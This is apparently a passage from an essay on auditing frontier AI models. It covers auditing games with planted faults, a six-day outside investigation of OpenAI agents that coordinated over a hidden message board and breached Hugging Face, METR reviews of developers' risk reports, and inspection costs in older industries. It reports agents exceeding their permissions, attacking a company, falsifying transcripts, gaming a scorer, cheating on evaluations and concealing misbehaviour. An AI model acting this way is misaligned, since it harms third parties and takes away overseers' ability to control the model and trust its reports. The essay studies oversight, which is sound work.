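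But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The organisers of the Marks game and of AuditBench trained their models not to confess, and a model with a natural fault may have had no such training. Even so, some planted behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary conversation, and the AuditBench agent reliably found them without special tools. The way a fault was planted can affect the difficulty as much as the fault itself. With the same 14 behaviours, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group best resembles a future frontier model.

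These results are also hard to apply to frontier models because the audited models were much smaller. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks have 865 parameters each, going by their published layer sizes. The largest probes in the fairness task had 200,000, which made the auditor more than 200 times as large as the model it examined. A frontier model is larger than its auditor, and by a far greater factor. The 70-billion-parameter models in the other studies are a better guide, but they are well below the frontier and probably worse at recognising a test. A success rate from one of these games is therefore not an estimate of how often auditors would catch a fault in a current frontier model.

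Auditors could get closer to such an estimate if the developer made several copies of the model, planted faults in some of them, and mixed the copies in with the original, much as Treutlein and colleagues did. The more of the planted faults the auditors found, the stronger the evidence from a clean report that the original had no faults, at least of a similar kind. The developer would have to do the extra training, and someone other than the auditors would have to choose the faults.

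## The six-day outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

Unlike the players of an auditing game, people who investigate a real incident never learn for certain whether they were right. They also have to rely on whatever records the incident left. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much outsiders can learn under those conditions.

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym's hacking exercises. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.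 About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

### Getting a nearly complete record

OpenAI first invited the two METR staff and their colleague from Redwood Research for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents outside the selection might have behaved differently. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

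On their second visit, the investigators measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found transcripts for three of the 15 attack messages, and OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

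For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple text search for the message board's location. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators again traced 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93, a likely author for six, and nothing for one. They conclude that their transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. However, one miss in 100 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7%, so this sample can't guarantee much more than 95%.

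The transcripts capture a smaller share of what those agents did, a little over 90%, because many have gaps or stop early. Tracing the sampled messages would also have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and so would the text search. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere, but judged this to be a small minority of the traffic.

The investigators changed their findings after seeing the fuller record. They learned only on the third visit that agents had altered what some of the transcripts showed. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the other agents' work.

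### Reading the record with AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million, the whole set held 6.5 billion tokens, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to finish. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

The investigators' main tool was a "sweep". The model read every transcript in sections short enough to process at once, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to warn a human. For each example, it wrote an explanation and gave an importance rating from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated examples and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could against the transcripts. They ran 12 sweeps over the full set, and their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

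The investigators also had to work out when things happened, because the transcripts did not give times for individual actions. They searched for moments when an agent had seen a clock, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 2 p.m. at step 100 and 3 p.m. at step 200, they would date step 150 to 2:30. They tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. It was accurate in most cases, though one very slow action could make an estimate inaccurate.

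The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The results also depended on definitions. By a narrow standard, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but about 50% did by a looser one.

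Bias is harder to correct than random error, because having the same model read more does not remove it. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader flagged the first for possibly overstating the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". Semafor points out that this was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack.

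GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer might have given them a useful second opinion.

### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues' most important finding is that the agents' most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents had found a way to generate correct answers within hours of meeting on the board, but they mistakenly believed the scorer would reject answers they had not earned. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. OpenAI writes that the agents attacked Hugging Face to solve their tasks, having inferred that it might host solutions. The two accounts overlap, because some agents did look for solutions as well.

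To choose a remedy, a developer needs to know why a model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter on destructive commands should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around the filter. In OpenAI's case, a developer who thought the agents wanted answers might lock the answers away, but that would do little about agents that already had the answers and wanted to fool the scorer.

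In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) credits the outside investigators with new details of how the message board worked, and notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions without quoting them. Each agent was to use one specified flaw in the target software, and would supposedly fail if it used any other approach. Wijk and colleagues also found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did.

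Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary, and say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Tens of thousands of messages show that agents cooperated on a large scale, and a few errors by the AI readers would not change that. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much weaker, because it depends on the AI readers having looked for such cases and found few. Wijk and colleagues accept that their searches may have missed clearer examples.

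### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

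OpenAI defined the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. By the company's account, agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Agents also continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. An outside auditor would surely want to examine that decision, but it was not among the seven questions.

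The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test the motive directly. They could otherwise have given the model an impossible task, told it truthfully that the scorer checked only the answer, and watched whether it still tried to find out how the scorer worked.

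OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so some published passages are paraphrases. It also cut some context on how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

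Readers cannot check that statement, but it publicly commits the investigators to a specific claim. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Some critics say an investigation should not be called independent when the company under investigation controls access and can redact the report. In a commentary quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena write that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes.

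Arnold and Llerena overlook Hugging Face, which published its own forensic analysis on 29 July. But Hugging Face could learn from its own systems only what the agents did there, and the evidence of why they did it was at OpenAI. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not obliged to publish this much detail and let the outside researchers in voluntarily. With no law requiring OpenAI to give them access, investigators who insisted on better terms might have got none.

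### What METR had asked for

In late July, shortly before the first visit, METR had set out what a full investigation of a serious incident should involve. It wanted independent researchers to lead the investigation, or at least review it in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would establish what the models did and why, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

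| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with over 90% of the activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since causes in training were out of scope |
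| Retraining without parts of the data, to see whether the behaviour changes | None, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigators got most of what they needed to describe the incident, but almost nothing that would let them trace its causes in training. METR had allowed for a narrower first investigation in its proposal, saying it could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits that description well, but it was not the full investigation METR had in mind.

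### Which limits came from the system

The claim that frontier models cannot be audited should be judged by the limits that would remain even if a developer gave investigators everything they asked for. One such limit is the volume of text. More people and more time would have allowed more checking, but any investigation on this scale will depend on AI readers.

Unreliable records also made the investigation harder. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained outputs that agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler falsification would have been harder to spot. Agents had also gained administrator access to a system running the message board's software by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents. They could have deleted messages, though Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely. Developers can reduce this problem by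 keeping logs where agents cannot reach them.

These limits make an investigation less certain, but people can still estimate how much the AI readers miss without reading everything. If they read 300 randomly chosen stretches of transcript in which a sweep found nothing, and they find nothing either, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that the sweep missed something in fewer than 1 in 100 such stretches. This works however long the record is, but it is less reassuring about rare behaviour. If there were 30,000 such stretches, the sweep could still have missed something in nearly 300 of them.

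OpenAI could change all of the limits on the investigation: the seven questions, the dates, the missing model, the redactions and the six days. When it relaxed some of its terms, the share of the activity that the transcripts covered rose from about 30% on the second visit to over 90% on the third, nine days later, although the incident was as large and complicated as before.

OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use its model, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. If the transcripts held 6.5 billion tokens, 12 sweeps would have taken about 32 hours at the first limit and a little over three at the last. By the third visit, the investigators were limited more by their own time than by computing. They did not have time on that visit to read and use much of the analysis from three of the 12 sweeps, including the one on how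 agents evaded security checks.

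## What outside reviewers have achieved before and between releases

OpenAI allowed an outside review after its agents had attacked another company. More often, developers invite reviewers before anything has gone wrong, either to test a model shortly before release or to examine how the company uses its models internally. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that the release date matters less than it used to because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

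### One review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR first wrote a private report for each company, then published the public report after the companies had approved the non-public facts it could disclose.

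To judge whether AI agents inside these companies might start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, METR considered their means, their motive and their opportunity.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it. It wrote in its progress report that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. As for motive, agents stuck on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. The companies' monitoring caught a lot of bad behaviour, though its quality varied and METR found weaknesses.

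METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

This conclusion puts a limit on a risk without predicting how a model would respond to every prompt. A robust rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity together, so METR could rule it out by showing that the agents lacked the means. The limit holds only while the agents lack those means. METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the review period ended, and time horizons would have grown by about half in that time if they double every 3.6 months. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits that forecast fairly well, although OpenAI had started those agents itself.

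The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

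METR also let companies remove or anonymise non-public information. It told readers only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting detail was removed without notice. To protect its working relationships, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a regulator could learn from the report that the four companies shared a problem but not which of them handled it worst.

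### Checking a developer's argument

A reviewer can also check whether the evidence supports a developer's own case for safety. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

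METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this survey evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance of less than 50%. Estimates of 1% and 45% would both have led to that answer, so even a unanimous survey could not show that the risk was very low. The question also appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards low answers.

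Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, however well Anthropic ran its survey. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research.

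Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. From an earlier review, METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

Even so, METR had to take several things on trust. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could say only that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the five employees. It lacked expertise in fields such as biology, so it did not investigate in depth Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other sciences. METR found the published summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with what Anthropic had told it privately, but this does not establish that Anthropic's account is true.

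METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey result, so it wrote an updated version of its review that dropped two objections. METR recommends that readers use the original version. The main objections remained in both versions because Anthropic could correct its summary but could not go back and give staff a finer choice of answers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. It says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model on 5 February. METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May.

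Anthropic did not use its right to veto the review, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. That gave METR some protection, because people would have noticed if no review appeared.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows what a reviewer can learn from the private version of a document. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

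In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found, without testing any models, that Anthropic's public wording had conveyed more certainty than the company's own analysis supported.

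*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which a small METR team examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other developers' models. This range is too wide to establish whether a company has passed a threshold of two.

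The public also has few ways to check the estimate. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

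### Ten business days with a new model

Reviews before a release are much shorter. In September 2026, METR had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). METR tried to establish whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

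Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing produced findings consistent with the company's determination. Readers could easily take this as outside confirmation that the model was below Anthropic's threshold. But if the statement refers to METR's work, METR had expressly not tried to verify whether the model was below that threshold.

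A short evaluation can also fail to produce a usable measurement. In June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) began to estimate the model's time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In some cases it extracted hidden information about the expected answer instead of solving the task. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

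| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

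Reviewers of Anthropic's models have also come to depend more on the developer's figures. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on Anthropic's information and its own knowledge of earlier models and trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, which METR supplemented with its own tests. As outside tests become less able to find the limits of a model's abilities, verifying the developer's numbers becomes more important, and two weeks of API access do not allow that.

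When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it knew from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI had reported to it that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably detect worse ones. METR published the evaluation on 26 June. The attack on Hugging Face, which came to light about three weeks later, tested this reasoning.

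The attack is only partial evidence against METR's reasoning, because most of the agents ran on a different model and OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity beforehand. METR had also warned that models might be learning to evade monitoring, and that an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation could not rule this out because that requires deep access to internal systems. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

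Some of the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed are consistent with testers' complaints about having days instead of weeks and sharing one rate-limited connection. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results. The last row comes from METR's summaries.

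| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days each |

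These periods are short but have not steadily shrunk. METR had longer with Opus 5.5 than with o1-preview two years earlier. But many developers disclose nothing, so the list may not be typical.

Testers can also do less in the same number of days than they used to, because tasks have become longer. A rate limit can therefore matter as much as the number of days. With a fast enough connection, testers could do many of GPT-6 Astra's 42.6-hour runs on Zero Energy at once. If a rate limit forced them to do one at a time, they could finish only one run in three days, or seven in two weeks.

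Evaluators can decline to give a verdict when they have too little time. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and a second version on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, according to miclchen, and released the model without Apollo's assessment.

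### What companies did with the findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often developers act on what outside evaluators find. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

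Casper and his colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the evaluation.

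They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, and companies may have acted on some of them. A company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded, and so would one that announced the fix without saying who found the problem. Companies sometimes have good reason to be quiet, since describing a repaired safeguard in detail can help people attack it. The 25 findings with a documented response are better read as a minimum. The true response rate could be much higher than 14%, and public records can't show how much higher.

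An unpublished response is of limited use to the public, because outsiders can't check whether the fix works and other developers can't learn from it. A developer could improve the public record with little effort by publishing a short reply to each serious finding, even if it kept the technical details confidential.

The study covers published findings, so it also leaves out what evaluators tell companies in private. METR's private reports to the four companies may have led to changes that outsiders could not count. The study's definition of a response also would not capture every useful effect of a review. For example, if Anthropic corrected its account of the survey because of METR, the risk report would be more accurate, although no model or safeguard would have changed.

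Nearly all this work has depended on the developer's consent. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three concern open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The developer of a closed model can avoid an outside review before release by not offering one. METR's reviews show that outsiders can find errors in a developer's case and put bounds on particular risks at several leading companies. But they have not proved that any model is safe. At most, METR has concluded that a particular harm was unlikely, or could not have gone far, with the models that existed at the time.

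## How other industries pay for and staff inspection

Outside reviewers have examined frontier models with small teams, donated money and free credits. Older industries inspect complex systems on a much larger scale, so their records can be used to judge whether an AI audit costs too much.

### What inspection costs elsewhere

American public companies paid a record $18.7 billion to have their accounts audited in the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026*. Financial Executives International's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value* reports that the median company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid $7.96 million the year before. As the title suggests, not all of them think the audit is worth the fee, but the law requires it.

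Government staff tend to inspect the more dangerous industries. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine inspection systems and found that public bodies were most involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, and checks were costly or exposed sensitive information.

| What is inspected | Inspectors | Who pays | Approximate cost as a share of revenue |
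|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Private firms, 69% of fees going to the largest four | The audited company | 0.06% to 0.12% |
| National banks | About 3,500 government staff | The banks | 0.2% |
| Aircraft designs | About 1,800 government staff | Mostly taxpayers and air passengers | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Nuclear plants | About 2,800 government staff | Mostly the plants' owners | 1.6% |

Only the first of these shares comes from a survey of fees. The others are rough calculations for the United States:

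- For banks, the budget of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is about $1.2 billion. Those banks hold about two-thirds of the industry's assets, so they probably earn about two-thirds of its roughly $1 trillion in net revenue.
- For aircraft, Stein and colleagues calculate that 1,800 inspectors would correspond to 600 to 900 in an industry with revenue of $25 billion. That implies revenue of $50 billion to $75 billion for aviation. At an assumed $200,000 each, the inspectors cost $360 million.
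- For nuclear power, a large reactor might sell 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $40 each, or $320 million, and its owner pays an annual fee of about $5 million. Hourly charges for inspections come on top.

These figures exclude what companies spend on their own tests and paperwork, which in aviation is probably much more than the government spends.

### A fund of 0.1% of revenue

If frontier developers with a combined $100 billion in yearly revenue paid 0.1% of it into an audit fund, the fund would receive $100 million a year. METR prices a two-month investigation at over $10 million, so the fund could pay for nearly ten a year.

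Financial audit fees are close to that rate. Financial Executives International found that companies with revenue between $1 billion and $5 billion pay 0.116% of it in audit fees, while those above $5 billion pay 0.057%. On $100 billion of revenue, those rates would yield $116 million and $57 million. A rate of 0.1% is somewhat more than a very large company pays for its audit, but much less than a nuclear plant pays for inspection. At the nuclear rate, the developers would owe $1.6 billion a year. That is a serious expense, but reactor owners have stayed in business while paying about that rate for years.

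Revenue is an awkward base for the fee, however. A developer with $50 million in sales would contribute $50,000, which would not pay for much of an audit, so the fund would have to spend according to risk rather than contribution. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise selling to anyone. Such a company could train a dangerous model and owe almost nothing, unless the fee were based on the computing power used in training.

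### Failures that money did not prevent

Enron, an energy trader, reported revenue of about $101 billion for 2000, close to the total in the example above. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. The audit fee was 0.025% of reported revenue, which Enron's accounting had inflated. A higher fee probably wouldn't have helped, because Andersen already had $52 million a year to lose by offending its client. Stein and colleagues cite the information auditors withheld in that scandal as a reason to give governments access to what auditors know.

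The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who had this role. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and the officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change in time. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

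In other cases, inspectors had warning of a problem but were slow to act. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and considered ordering it to close by the end of the year, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve.

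Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest parallel to an AI model that detects when it is being tested. Their software detected the official laboratory test and fully ran the emission controls only during that test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, whereas more laboratory tests would have cost more without revealing it.

Inspection may still be useful despite these cases, since nobody reports the accidents it prevents. But its price was not the main problem in any of them. An AI audit fund could have plenty of money and still fail if developers' staff did most of the checking, or if nobody had to act on what auditors found.

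### Where AI is different

An accountant checks figures against written rules that have developed over decades. Two competent auditors with the same ledger may disagree about a valuation, but they know which rules apply. AI auditors lack such rules. For example, they have no accepted way to count cheating by a model, although the choice of method changed METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold. Brundage and colleagues want someone to measure how often AI auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They also note that conventional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change dramatically within months.

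Aircraft designs change slowly. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type, and the manufacturer may then build it for decades. A $10 million inspection of a design that stays in production for 20 years costs $500,000 a year. If an AI developer replaces its best model every four months and each new model needs a $10 million inspection, the cost is $30 million a year. Two such developers would use $60 million of the $100 million fund.

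The comparison with accounting therefore shows that large companies can afford a fee of this size, but not that the fee would buy as much assurance about an AI model. Accounting audits are inexpensive partly because the rules are settled and the client's books change little from year to year.

AI auditors do have fewer things to inspect than nuclear inspectors or financial auditors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to send people to more than 90 reactors, and accounting firms audit thousands of companies. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, and every copy of a model has the same weights. Stein and colleagues think the small number of developers might make it practical for public bodies to do the most sensitive tests themselves, even if they work less efficiently than private firms.

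### How many auditors there are

METR had about 35 staff in August 2026. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report, its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was constrained by a shortage of people. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked it for help, and Barnes said the work far exceeded its capacity.

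METR's finances support her claim. It announced that month that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, that would pay all 35 for about four years, before any spending on computing. METR could afford to grow if it could find people to hire.

AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits and develop standards for them, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI aimed to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years. But AVERI does not conduct audits, so its staff do not add directly to the number of auditors.

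The UK AISI is larger. Its predecessor, a taskforce, received £100 million from the British government in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, a $100 million fund could employ about 215 people if it spent nothing on computing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people on a single threat. They call this a rough approximation. Their results range from fewer than 30 people to 2,000, depending on which industry they scale to AI's size. They also based the estimate on an AI industry worth $25 billion, and revenue has since grown much faster than the number of developers to inspect.

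### Must auditors match developers role for role?

Shortages look even worse by the standard Maurice Chiodo described to Krywko, which requires an audit team to have a counterpart for every development role.

Chiodo's point is about kinds of expertise, which makes it stronger than a demand for equal numbers. Requiring equal numbers would rule out inspection in almost every industry, including those where it works tolerably well. METR admitted that it lacked the biological knowledge to examine part of Anthropic's risk report in depth. A team with one specialist for each of 20 roles would meet Chiodo's standard with 20 people, but four such teams would need 80, more than twice METR's staff.

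The rule still seems too strict for some work. An auditor can check whether a committee met before a release, or whether logged answers broke a written policy, without knowing how to train a model. To judge whether the developer's training method could have taught the model to hide its intentions, the auditor probably does need someone who has trained models in a similar way.

Anthropic employs thousands of people, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to record what the company is doing, let alone check it. METR could not keep a complete record, but auditors in other industries check samples. The more immediate problem is that METR has too few staff to work inside many companies at once. Six of its staff are to have employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Irwin (2026) in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*.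 If Google, Meta and OpenAI each took a team of the same size, METR would have 11 people left for everything else.

### Where more auditors could come from

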